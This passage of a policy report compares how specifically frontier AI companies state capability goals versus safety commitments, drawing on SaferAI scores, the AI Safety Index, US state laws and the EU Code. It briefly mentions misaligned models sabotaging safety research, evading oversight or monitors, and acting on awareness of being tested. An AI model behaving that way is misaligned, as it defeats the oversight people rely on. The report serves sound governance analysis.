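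A company can receive 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent on a criterion. Ten per cent means the company barely mentions the subject, and 50 per cent means it gives decent detail but leaves important gaps. Firm wording such as "we will" is supposed to score higher than "we may consider". Two researchers did the first round of scoring, and two others reviewed all the results for consistency.

Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, got 24 per cent, Meta 21 and Google DeepMind 20. Microsoft and Amazon each got 18, xAI and Nvidia each got 16, Magic got 11, Naver 10 and Cohere 8. The median was 18 per cent. Six more companies, including Mistral, had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish frameworks but had not done so.

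These scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational, since AI companies have had only a few years to develop practices that nuclear operators developed over decades. To see what was already achievable, they calculated that a company adopting the highest-scoring existing practice on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

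That figure is good evidence that companies could be more specific, because a competitor has already put each of those commitments in writing. It is weaker evidence that they could keep them all. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, and a company further from building a dangerous model may find it easier to make promises about one.

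The room for improvement also varies by subject. For governance, the combined best practices score 75 per cent and the median company scores 20. AI companies could copy the risk officers and internal auditors that banks and nuclear operators have long had, but seven of the twelve frameworks don't mention internal audit of AI risks. For risk analysis, the combined best practices score only 39 per cent, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out how to do it well for frontier AI.

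### What the frameworks leave undecided

Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when they describe major steps like pausing development. They usually leave the final decision to their executives, and outsiders have little basis for predicting what they will do.

All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent for defining a risk tolerance, the most risk they are willing to accept. A complete definition needs both a severity and a probability, for example less than a 1 per cent chance per year of causing more than $500 million in damage. Some companies give the severity. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. But Stelling and colleagues could not tell what probability of such harm OpenAI would accept. The definition is consistent with releasing a model that has a one-in-a-million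 chance of causing it or one that has a one-in-ten chance.

Companies also tend to promise to develop safeguards without specifying them in advance. Google DeepMind, for instance, describes "iterative and flexible tailoring of mitigations" to the risks it encounters. This may be sensible when nobody knows which safeguards will work, but outsiders then have nothing to assess until the danger has arrived.

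The frameworks' weakest safeguards are those against loss of control. SaferAI looked for what it calls assurance processes, which provide positive evidence that a model won't cause harm despite its dangerous abilities. The median score was 6 per cent, and OpenAI had the highest, at 30 per cent. Anthropic committed to making an affirmative case for safety but gave no plan for doing so. Google DeepMind wrote that it was "actively researching approaches", without identifying them or estimating when they would be ready. OpenAI described how a safe model should behave, but not how it would measure that behaviour.

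The median calculated from the published scores is about 28 per cent for security against model theft and 25 per cent for safeguards against misuse. Amazon scored 74 per cent on security, partly because it named the encryption standards it uses. The average company is much less specific about keeping control of a model than about preventing its theft.

Two companies revised their frameworks while SaferAI was scoring them, and both became less specific. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind gave twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example of substantially faster AI progress. In the current version, 3.0, it replaced this figure with "historical rates". It also removed the names of three internal councils. xAI dropped a commitment to have outside experts test its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" in several places. Stelling and colleagues point out that the companies' internal practices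 may not have changed. But without an explanation from the company, outsiders can't tell whether it learned something or lowered its standards.

### Presence, quality and weights

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assess whether companies make commitments, not how good those commitments are. A company could set a capability threshold too high to catch a dangerous model, or choose an incompetent auditor, and still score well. The six-feature checklist has the same weakness. This is a serious limitation for judging which company is safest, but less serious for measuring specificity.

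A bigger problem is that SaferAI lowers a company's total score for both vague commitments and missing ones. A company that describes one safeguard perfectly but has no risk committee, internal audit or whistleblower protection will get a low score. So the median company's score of 18 per cent does not mean that its promises are 18 per cent specific. The scores on individual criteria are more useful than the total for measuring specificity.

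Some important differences also have little effect on the total score because of the weights. Pause policy counts for 3.25 per cent of the total, because it makes up a fifth of the marks for putting a risk tolerance into practice, which make up 65 per cent of one of the four main parts. A company that scored 50 per cent for its pause policy and then deleted it would lose only about 1.6 points overall. Assurance processes count for another 3.75 per cent, while listing the known risks and justifying any omissions counts for 10 per cent.

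Some individual scores are questionable. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI all received 50 per cent for pause policy, although xAI had written only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". Under SaferAI's rule, this should have scored lower than Meta's clear commitment to stop. xAI also scored zero for measurable limits on its misuse safeguards, even though its August 2025 framework required a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions, but SaferAI may have classified that limit differently. Readers can check these judgements because SaferAI published its reasoning, but a difference of one or two points between companies means very little.

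SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third, and disclosed that it had done so. It scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which still included a promise to pause that Anthropic later removed. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the 2025 scores are best read as a record of the frameworks before this year's rewrites.

### How the AI Safety Index forms its grades

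The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index covers far more than safety frameworks. It has 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, current harms and information sharing. The institute collected evidence until 3 June 2026 from company documents, press reports, benchmark results and a survey, which five of the nine companies answered.

Seven outside experts then graded the companies, though not every expert graded every domain. They used absolute standards, so a company could not get a good grade just by being better than its competitors. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades to get an overall grade.

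This method lets an expert give more weight to a serious problem than a fixed formula would. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means that every reviewer chose C or that half chose B and half chose D. They also can't work out how much any indicator contributed to the grade. SaferAI's method is more rigid but much easier to check.

Small changes in the overall grades mean little. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 in the Future of Life Institute's winter edition to 2.28 in the summer one. A C+ starts at 2.3, so its grade in the summer table dropped to a C, although the accompanying text still lists it as a C+. Anthropic's score went from 2.67 to 2.66 while the company abandoned its best-known safety promise. The institute had also added two indicators and a new reviewer, so even a larger change would have been hard to interpret.

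The table below shows how the five companies discussed so far scored in SaferAI's study (percentages) and the summer index (letter grades).

| Company | Whole framework | Loss-of-control safeguards | Safety frameworks domain | Existential safety domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 14% | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 30% | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | C | D |
| Meta | 21% | 8% | C- | F |
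| xAI | 16% | 0% | D | F |

The two rankings of frameworks are similar, but they are not independent. For the safety frameworks domain, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on SaferAI's evidence, although the institute's own reviewers chose the grades. The reviewers also considered factors other than the frameworks. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have not published a framework, still received a D-, partly because they have dedicated safety teams.

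### What an existential safety grade measures

Critics who say that AI companies have no plan for controlling advanced AI often rely on the existential safety grades in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral were among the companies that got an F. The institute writes that no company "exceeds C-", which is true but misleading, because the highest grade in its table is D+.

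Only one of the four indicators in this domain concerns a company's strategy. The others cover its internal monitoring and control, its published safety research and its support for outside researchers. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored above the rest only because of their safety research and their support for outside researchers. It quotes a judgement that even these three had "no explicit safety strategy". A company can therefore improve its grade by publishing good research even if it has no plan.

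That judgement is also hard to reconcile with the documents. In June 2026, Anthropic had a public roadmap with dated safety goals, including an alignment goal that it had not yet retired. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing the risk "sensible but entirely inadequate", which is a criticism of the plan's quality and implies that a plan exists.

Other criticisms would apply however specific a company was. One reviewer argued against relying mainly on interpretability because "detection is not prevention". Another objected to alignment as a company's main strategy, arguing that some of the worst harms so far came from chatbots that were too eager to please. If a company published an interpretability plan with a date, a budget and a measurable target, the first reviewer could still reasonably mark it down. The grades are mainly expert opinions about whether a company is prepared,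 and specificity is only a small part of that.

### The retreat from pause commitments

In its summer index, the Future of Life Institute also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approached a dangerous level. Readers can check this finding without relying on the index's grades. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

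The four changes differ in size. Anthropic replaced a general duty to pause with narrower conditions, while OpenAI only allowed itself to adjust its requirements in response to a competitor. A reviewer judged that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its plan. SaferAI gave version 3.0 only 10 per cent for pause policy, which supports that judgement. Meta's change is the least clear, because its old rule required stopping only if mitigation failed.

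Several of these companies now compare themselves with their competitors, which could weaken standards further. Two companies might each reserve the right to relax their safeguards if the other releases a dangerous model without equivalent protection. If one then releases such a model, even by mistake, the other can relax its safeguards, and a third company can cite both to justify doing the same. Stelling and colleagues warn that each reduction lowers the baseline for everyone else.

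The opposite argument is also reasonable. According to GovAI, Anthropic's main justification was that one company can't control the risk by stopping alone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds could disadvantage careful companies. These are good reasons to want a shared, enforced rule, but until one exists, the public has weaker promises.

Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that leading companies had "quietly backed away" from some safety protocols. "Quietly" fairly describes the changes SaferAI found at Google DeepMind and xAI, but not Anthropic's, which the company defended publicly and at length.

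Since the institute's June cutoff, xAI has adopted a rule on stopping development that is worded more strongly than its old one, and OpenAI has paused some of its training. Companies have therefore still paused under weaker promises, but such promises make it harder to predict when they will.

The retreat also affects the gap in specificity between capability plans and safety plans. None of the capability plans scored so far has earned the checklist's point for stating a consequence of failure, but several safety rules have. Promising to pause was one of the few ways companies were more specific about safety than about capabilities.

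### The institute's own advocacy

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the issues it grades. One of its indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. A company could oppose such a ban and still have a detailed safety plan. The institute also recommends that Anthropic reverse its change to the pause commitment.

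The direct effect on the grades is probably small. The endorsement is one of ten indicators in one of six domains, so if reviewers weighted all ten equally, it would make up a sixtieth of the overall grade. The institute has more influence through its choice of indicators, evidence and reviewers. It chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but one of them leads an organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. None of this affects the finding about pause commitments, because anyone can check it by comparing the old frameworks with the new ones.

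### The missing half of the comparison

Neither organisation scored capability roadmaps, so a low safety score does not show how much a company's safety plans and capability plans differ in specificity. Google DeepMind received a D for existential safety, but its AGI forecasts are also vague, and its safety and capability plans differ by at most two points on the checklist. Meta received an F, yet its rule on hacking tests is as specific as its target for its Prometheus data centre.

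SaferAI's study has the same limitation. It did not assess whether companies define success for their planned models, put someone in charge of each milestone or explain what happens if they miss one. OpenAI has done only some of this for its automated researcher. If capability roadmaps were graded as strictly and their median score was also 18 per cent, there would be no gap in specificity, but SaferAI's figures would be the same.

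## What the cases share and what could explain the gap

The table compares each company's most specific capability statement with the most specific safety rule it has in force in early December 2026. It also gives the score of each on the six-feature checklist.

| Company | Capability statement | Features it has | Safety statement | Features it has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Over 30 gigawatts of computing capacity for about $1.4 trillion | Object, quantity, test, resources (4) | Staff have 30 minutes to clear a security alarm or pause the activity | Object, quantity, test, owner, consequence (5) |
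| Anthropic | Up to a million Google chips, with over a gigawatt online in 2026 | Object, date, quantity, test, resources (5) | Public Constitution updated within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version | Object, trigger, quantity, test (4) |
| Google DeepMind | AGI in two to three years | Object, date, test (3) | No release or high-risk internal use if misalignment risk is unacceptable | Object, consequence (2) |
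| Meta | About one gigawatt at Prometheus in 2026 | Object, date, quantity, test, resources (5) | No deployment before harder tests if a model reaches 75 per cent on hacking challenges | Object, quantity, test, owner, consequence (5) |
| xAI | Grok 5 by the end of 2026 | Object, date, quantity, test, resources (5) | No development, release or use if risk is unacceptable | Object, consequence (2) |

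The capability statements average 4.4 points and the safety statements average 3.6. The gap is three points for xAI, one point each for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and zero for Meta. OpenAI's safety rule scores higher than its computing commitment.

All five capability statements have a test of success and four have a date, but no company says what it will do if it misses its target. Four of the five safety statements do include a consequence, but only Anthropic's has a trigger that outsiders can recognise. The other four companies act on alarms, test results or risk levels that only they can see. Outsiders can therefore often tell when a company has missed a capability target, but usually not when it should have applied a safety rule.

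Most of these statements also don't address the hardest questions. Three of the capability statements are about computing power rather than what a model will be able to do. The highest-scoring safety rules cover alarms, hacking tests and the upkeep of a document, none of which shows whether a model has the right goals. Companies are vaguer about future abilities and alignment, and the gap on those subjects is more consistent, ranging from one point at OpenAI to three at Anthropic, with Google DeepMind in between. The main exception is OpenAI's Superalignment promise of 2023, which scored four.

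A good explanation has to account for this pattern, including why OpenAI can set a 30-minute limit for an alarm but no date for any of its alignment work.

### Measurability

Researchers have benchmarks for capabilities but no agreed test of alignment. A company can promise that its next model will score 80 per cent on a programming test, but nobody knows what it would mean for a model to be 80 per cent aligned. If this is the main cause of the gap, we should expect companies to be exact about the kinds of safety they can measure, such as resistance to misuse, and vague about alignment.

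The cases mostly fit this explanation. Meta has a number for hacking, and Anthropic could compare its automated attacker with human bug hunters. SaferAI also gave much higher scores for safeguards against misuse than for assurance that a dangerous model would not cause harm.

METR is a useful comparison because it doesn't sell AI models. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample policy for an imaginary developer. A model reaches its hacking threshold when it can solve, half the time, challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before releasing such a model, the developer must check the identity of customers who want its advanced hacking abilities and monitor for misuse. The threshold for automated research is almost as exact. A model reaches it by either completing, half the time, machine learning projects of at least eight hours or more than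 doubling the speed of researchers' work.

METR gives no such number for sabotage by a misaligned model. It lists outcomes to prevent, such as a model undermining safety research, and tells the developer to use "state-of-the-art alignment methods". METR warns that the draft may not be its ideal policy and that the safeguards may be insufficient. Still, METR, which had no product to advertise, was also much less exact about alignment than about hacking.

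The difficulty of measuring safety explains why safety plans lack numbers and tests better than it explains why they lack dates, budgets and owners. Even when a company can measure something, it may not commit to a limit. Anthropic measures how often its models act on their awareness of being tested, but it hasn't said what percentage would be too high.

### Ignorance

Nobody knows how to align systems much smarter than people, so a company that announced a completion date would be guessing. OpenAI announced one in 2023 and will probably miss it. If ignorance explains the gap, we should expect companies to be vague about the results of alignment research and about any capability that depends on an unsolved problem. They could still be exact about how much they will spend on alignment research.

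Hassabis fits this prediction, since he names several abilities that AGI may still need but gives no date for any of them. OpenAI fits it less well, because it chose a month for a fully automated AI researcher even though nobody has built one. Pachocki could project the trend in the length of tasks that models complete, but alignment researchers have no comparable trend that they trust. Alignment plans may therefore lack dates more because researchers have no good measure of progress than because they don't know the solution.

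Not knowing how to solve a problem is also a poor excuse for not publishing a budget for work on it. Governments publish how much they spend on research into diseases that nobody can cure.

### Audience and cheap talk

A dated capability goal appeals to investors, who want to know when a company will have something to sell, and to engineers, who may join a company to work on an ambitious project. Missing the date may do the company little harm. xAI, for example, missed its first target for Grok 5 and set another. A safety plan mainly has to reassure people, and "we take safety seriously" may do this almost as well as a number that the company could fail to reach.

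Wanting to attract an audience explains why none of the capability statements includes a consequence of failure. It also fits the timing of Anthropic's warning about self-improving AI, which came days after the company confidentially filed to sell shares. But it is probably not the whole explanation, because customers buy abilities, and companies describe those less exactly than data centres. OpenAI, for example, never said how often its AI research intern had to succeed.

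The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel offered a better explanation for this difference in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). They studied what later became known as cheap talk, which is messages that take no money or effort to send, that the listener can't check and that don't bind the speaker. They found that the more the speaker's interests differ from the listener's, the vaguer the messages must be for the listener to believe them.

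Suppose a company knows how ready its safeguards are on a scale from 0 to 100. The public considers every score equally likely and wants to estimate the true one as accurately as possible. The company wants the public's estimate to be 10 points too high.

Exact reports can't work here, because if the public believed them, a company at 50 would report 60. The public would learn to subtract 10, the company would add more, and the reports would become uninformative. The company can still communicate truthfully with two vague words, saying "weak" if its score is below 30 and "ready" if it is above. The public then estimates 15 or 65, the middle of each range. A company at exactly 30 would like an estimate of 40, which is 25 points from either, so it doesn't care which word it uses. A company at 20 would like an estimate of 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it truthfully says "weak". A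 company at 50 would like an estimate of 60, which is closer to 65, so it truthfully says "ready".

If the company wants the public's estimate to be 10 points too high, it can credibly send at most two distinct messages. If it wants the estimate to be at least 25 points too high, nothing it says will be informative.

In this model, a company is vague because nobody would believe an exact figure from it. Precise statements become credible if someone can check them or if false ones are penalised. This fits the cases fairly well, since companies are exact about gigawatts, which outsiders can partly check, and vaguer about research interns and alignment, which outsiders can't check.

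The model is a limited explanation because it concerns reports about what the speaker already knows, while many safety statements are promises about what a company will do. It also describes how much listeners can learn from a statement, not how precise the company's figures will be. xAI's 50 per cent limit on lying was precise, but readers could learn little from it about whether an AI model was safe.

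### Competition

A company that promises to pause alone could lose its lead while its competitors build the same dangerous system. If competition explains the gap, we would expect companies to avoid promises that depend only on their own behaviour, ask for rules that bind everyone, and remain willing to make exact promises that require little sacrifice.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both made some of their safety rules depend on what competitors do and have proposed shared limits on the pace of development. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, Anthropic supported Senate Bill 53, while two technology industry groups opposed it. Amodei's 14-day delay is an exact promise that requires relatively little sacrifice. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* suggested that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable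 replacement.

But a company that worries about competitors can make a promise conditional without making it vague. For example, it could write that it will withhold a model above a certain hacking score unless a competitor has already released one with the same score. Competition also doesn't explain why DeepMind won't name the "governance function" that makes its decisions.

Competition can also push companies to be more specific. Stelling and colleagues point out that once one company has made a detailed commitment, the others find it harder to claim that such a commitment is impractical. They also cite evidence that companies respond to public assessments, especially when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators.

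### Legal exposure

A company may avoid a precise safety promise because somebody could enforce it. California made enforcement a much more realistic worry in September 2025 by enacting Senate Bill 53. New York followed with a similar law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois adopted Senate Bill 315 that summer, using what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the same core template.

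All three states require companies to publish and follow a safety framework if they train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the ten subjects that a framework must cover in California, and the other two states use nearly the same list. They include:

- thresholds for identifying models that could cause a catastrophe
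- the safeguards that follow from the company's tests
- the use of outside assessors
- the security of unreleased model weights
- the company's response to safety incidents
- risks from its internal use of its own models, including models that evade oversight

California requires a company's framework to describe how the company "approaches" every subject, but it doesn't set a required test score or a minimum strength for the safeguards. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state's Senate passed, uses California's wording.

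| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Detail required | How the company "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how it "handles" them | How it "approaches" them |
| Maximum penalty for breaking its own framework | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
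| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |

The same maximum penalties apply if a company publishes a framework that doesn't meet the requirements, fails to report a serious incident or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Only a state's attorney general can seek these penalties. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits over violations. California does not, and it lets employees who report dangers sue over retaliation.

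### Do the state laws reward vagueness?

An exact promise exposes a company to more legal risk than a vague one, even if the company acts the same way. If a company promises to test its models every three months and then misses a quarter, it has broken its framework and could face a fine. If it had promised to test "at appropriate intervals", the attorney general would have to prove that a six-month gap was inappropriate.

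A single $1 million fine would hardly matter to these companies, since it is 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company the laws cover. But Stelling and colleagues found that it was legally unclear what counts as one violation. If a company promised to monitor every training run and missed 200 of them, a court might find one violation or 200. In California the maximum penalty would be either $1 million or $200 million, and in New York it could reach $598 million. Because of this risk, a cautious lawyer would probably advise the company to write that it "may monitor" training runs.

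Other parts of the laws make precision less risky. If a company realises that it can't test every three months as promised, it can change the promise before breaking it, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Vagueness is also risky in New York, because the law requires detail and a framework that is too general might not comply. The risk depends on how strictly the state interprets "in detail", and a new office in its Department of Financial Services can write rules on this.

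Illinois's audits could push companies toward either vaguer or more specific frameworks. The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. The auditor must also have access to unredacted documents. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the company then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. A vague framework is easier to comply with, so it may produce a cleaner audit. But an auditor could embarrass a company by writing that its rules were too vague to test.

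California's law probably gives companies a slight incentive to be vague, and New York's probably gives them less of one. Neither can explain how the problem began, because Hastings-Woodhouse found vague safety plans in 2024, before any of these laws existed.

Legal exposure may explain more about where companies put their exact promises. Anthropic puts its dates in a separate Roadmap and says in its policy that they are not hard commitments. OpenAI announced its 30-minute rule in a post about the pace of development, before its promised revision of the Preparedness Framework. xAI removed its limit on lying in June 2026, when breaking it could already have led to a fine in California. Meta, by contrast, put its 75 per cent hacking threshold in the framework itself. Anthropic and xAI gave other reasons for rewriting their policies, so this evidence is only suggestive. Keeping exact promises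 out of the framework might not protect a company in court, because California defines a framework broadly, as a company's documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk.

### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires the developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce the risks of large-scale harm. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice or by other means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The obligations began in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. The Code sets no separate fine for a company that breaks its own framework, but under the Act the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

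The Code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, does require companies to estimate when they will reach higher levels of danger. For each major risk, a company defines measurable tiers, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. It then estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but the company must justify it and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

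The company must also describe the safeguards it would need at each tier, but a "high-level description" is enough, and it doesn't have to estimate when they will be ready. A company could therefore tell the Commission that its models have a 60 per cent chance of reaching the next tier by March 2028, and that it will then need "stronger monitoring". The Code could create a specificity gap even if the company didn't want one.

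Other parts of the Code should make safety plans more precise. A company must record how and why it changes its framework, which would have helped SaferAI interpret the changes at Google DeepMind and xAI. Before putting a model on the market, the company must also give the Commission's AI Office a detailed justification for considering the risk acceptable, and the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The Code itself is very exact in places. It defines one kind of attacker as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation.

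The public may see little of this precision, and the estimated dates may never be published. The AI Office receives the complete framework within five business days of its approval, but a company only has to publish a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The summary can leave out sensitive commercial information.

### How the law treats business forecasts

American law gives companies considerable protection when they make predictions about their business. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors generally can't win a lawsuit over a listed company's forward-looking statement if the company labelled it as one and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without such warnings, investors must prove that whoever made the statement actually knew it was false. The protection covers management's plans for future products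 as well as financial forecasts. It doesn't cover statements made in connection with a company's first sale of shares to the public, and it doesn't stop the Securities and Exchange Commission from taking action.

Courts also tend to dismiss lawsuits over vaguely optimistic statements, which lawyers call puffery, because reasonable investors don't rely on them. So a listed company can talk about the future fairly safely either by being exact and adding warnings or by being vague.

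California law gives companies less protection for safety promises. Its ban on false statements about catastrophic risk exempts statements that were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. A company that breaks its framework has no similar exemption, although the size of the fine depends on how serious the violation is.

For example, if Meta gave investors proper warnings and Prometheus then opened a year late, it would be well protected against a lawsuit over the original date. If Meta deployed a model without the harder hacking tests that its framework requires, California could seek a fine even if Meta had fully intended to run them. The difference is partly reasonable, because a late data centre mainly hurts investors, while a model deployed without those tests could hurt anyone. But it also means that a company takes less legal risk by stating an exact date for a data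 centre than by stating an exact rule for a safety test.

Legislators could reduce this difference without excusing broken safety rules. They could let a company mark some parts of its framework as goals, and protect it from fines for missing one if it promptly explained why. Anthropic already does something similar voluntarily. The European Code has a milder version, since its signatories recognise that the AI Office will treat information about their future business as "subject to change".

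### Secrecy

Some details of a safety plan would help attackers. If a company published exactly what its monitors look for, a thief or a misaligned model could learn to evade them. Other details might help competitors, which was Anthropic's reason for redacting much of the evidence in METR's November review.

Secrecy seems to explain only part of the gap. If it explained all of it, the missing details should be ones that are dangerous to publish, and companies should show fuller plans to people they trust. Anthropic does give its staff and board an unredacted Roadmap, and Meta withholds its detailed threat scenarios. But it is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing which committee at DeepMind approves a release, or when Anthropic will next publish an alignment goal.

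The state laws make secrecy a weaker excuse for vague safety plans. A company can redact its framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. It could therefore write an exact plan and black out the sensitive numbers, and readers would know something was missing. If it writes only "appropriate monitoring", it has redacted nothing and doesn't have to explain what it left out.

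### Which explanations imply bad incentives

The measurability and ignorance explanations don't imply bad behavior, because even a company that sincerely wanted to publish a precise alignment plan would face both problems, as METR's draft suggests. But companies have some control over how long these problems last. They decide how much to spend on measuring alignment, and they have less reason to spend heavily if a good test might delay a profitable model. The lack of measures could therefore partly result from bad incentives.

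The audience and competition explanations do imply bad incentives, though of different kinds. If investors reward a date for Grok 5 and nobody rewards a date for an alignment test, a company gains by being specific only about Grok 5. Competition can produce a similar result even if every company would prefer to be careful. That problem comes more from the situation than from any company's motives, and a rule that applied to all of them could fix it, but the rule would not make investors care about alignment.

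Laws meant to make companies keep their promises also give them a reason to make fewer promises, which legislators did not intend. Secrecy is harder to judge as an explanation. A company can legitimately withhold details of a monitoring system to protect it from attackers, but it can give the same reason to hide that it has no plan. An auditor with access to the full document could tell the difference.

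Measurability probably explains more of the pattern than any other cause, because it accounts for the contrast between hacking and alignment within the same company. But it doesn't explain why alignment plans so rarely include a budget, a responsible person or a date for the next report. A company can provide all of these without a benchmark or a scientific breakthrough, and most would reveal little to an attacker. Bad incentives are a more plausible explanation for leaving them out, although a company may not have decided yet, as Anthropic says of its next alignment goals.

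## How an outside reviewer could measure the gap

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute scored only safety plans, so a reviewer measuring the gap would have to score capability statements by the same procedure. Researchers in accounting, climate finance and political science have already tested most of the methods this would require.

### Measures from finance, climate and elections

Listed American companies must describe their main risks in their annual reports, and investors have long complained that these sections are boilerplate. *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) measured how specific the sections were, using software that counted names of people, places and organisations, along with sums of money, percentages, dates and times, then divided the total by the number of words. A sentence naming China and Microsoft would score higher than one about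 "a region" and "a supplier".

The study applied this method to 14,865 annual reports filed between 2006 and 2011 and found about five specific words in every hundred. Accounting students also rated a sample of the risk sections. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with the software's scores, so the software captured part of what readers mean by "specific", but far from all of it.

Hope and colleagues found that share prices moved more in the days around a report's publication when its risk section was more specific. The effect was small, about 0.08 percentage points for a typical difference in specificity, compared with an average movement of 4 per cent. They also found that companies that spent more on research wrote less specific risk sections, which they attributed to fear of helping competitors. AI companies spend heavily on research, so this supports the idea that secrecy partly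 explains their vague safety plans.

Counting names and numbers can't distinguish plans from past events. A sentence listing three past partners and two past dates would score higher than "we will stop training if the monitor fails". A reviewer could use the count to quickly check human scores, but not to replace them.

Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions*, trained a language model on climate texts to classify whole passages, then used it to find climate commitments in 14,584 annual reports from about 1,500 large companies. Their "cheap talk index" is the share of a company's commitments that are not specific, so a company with 20 commitments, 15 of them vague, would score 0.75. Between 2010 and 2020, commitments grew by nearly 20 per cent, while cheap talk grew by almost 80 per cent.

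Bingler and colleagues found that companies with vaguer climate commitments increased their emissions more. Companies that publicly supported a well-known set of disclosure recommendations were no less vague than others, and possibly vaguer. Companies under direct pressure from an organised group of investors were less vague. These are correlations, but they suggest that endorsing a disclosure standard is weak evidence that a company's plans are specific.

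A reviewer should also record commitment and specificity separately. *Discourse vs emissions* (2025) reports that 42.9 per cent of the firms without explicit climate commitments still gave specific information about climate. Similarly, OpenAI published exact figures about its training pause without promising to pause again.

Political scientists have the most experience of checking promises. In *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2016) tested 18,743 pledges from 54 election campaigns in 12 countries. The final version covers over 20,000. They counted a statement as a pledge only if a researcher could check whether the party had kept it. Parties that entered government kept 59 per cent of their pledges at least partly, a higher share than most voters assume.

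That definition works for measuring whether politicians keep their promises, but it doesn't work for studying vagueness. It excludes sentences such as "we support fair treatment for all", and a reviewer of safety plans needs to count the AI equivalents of those sentences.

### The coding protocol

A reviewer could combine these methods in seven steps:

1. **Fix the companies, the period and the rules.** The reviewer publishes all three before reading the documents, so that nobody can adjust them to get a preferred result. The closing date matters. Anthropic had a dated alignment goal on 30 September 2026 but not a month later.
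2. **Collect matching documents.** Executives speak more loosely on a livestream than lawyers write in a policy. The reviewer should therefore compare interviews with interviews, blog posts with blog posts, and formal policies with formal announcements to investors.
3. **Extract every forward-looking statement.** This includes forecasts, goals, commitments and conditional rules, however vague, but not reports of past work. Two people should do it independently, because this step is harder than it looks. When nine of Thomson's researchers marked the pledges in one manifesto, pairs of them agreed only 74 per cent of the time. They agreed 93 per cent of the time on whether a party had kept a pledge.
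4. **Merge repeated statements.** If a company changes a date or a number, the reviewer scores the latest version and keeps the earlier one for checking follow-through.
5. **Hide the company's name.** An assistant replaces "Claude" or "Grok" with "the model" and shuffles the statements. Coders will still recognise some of them, but they will have fewer chances to reward a company they like.
6. **Score the six features.** Two coders work separately and give each statement 0 or 1 for each feature on the checklist. They also record its subject: infrastructure, model abilities, security and misuse, or alignment.
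7. **Report the agreement, the gap and its uncertainty.** The reviewer publishes every statement with both coders' scores, so that readers can challenge individual decisions.

### Measuring agreement between coders

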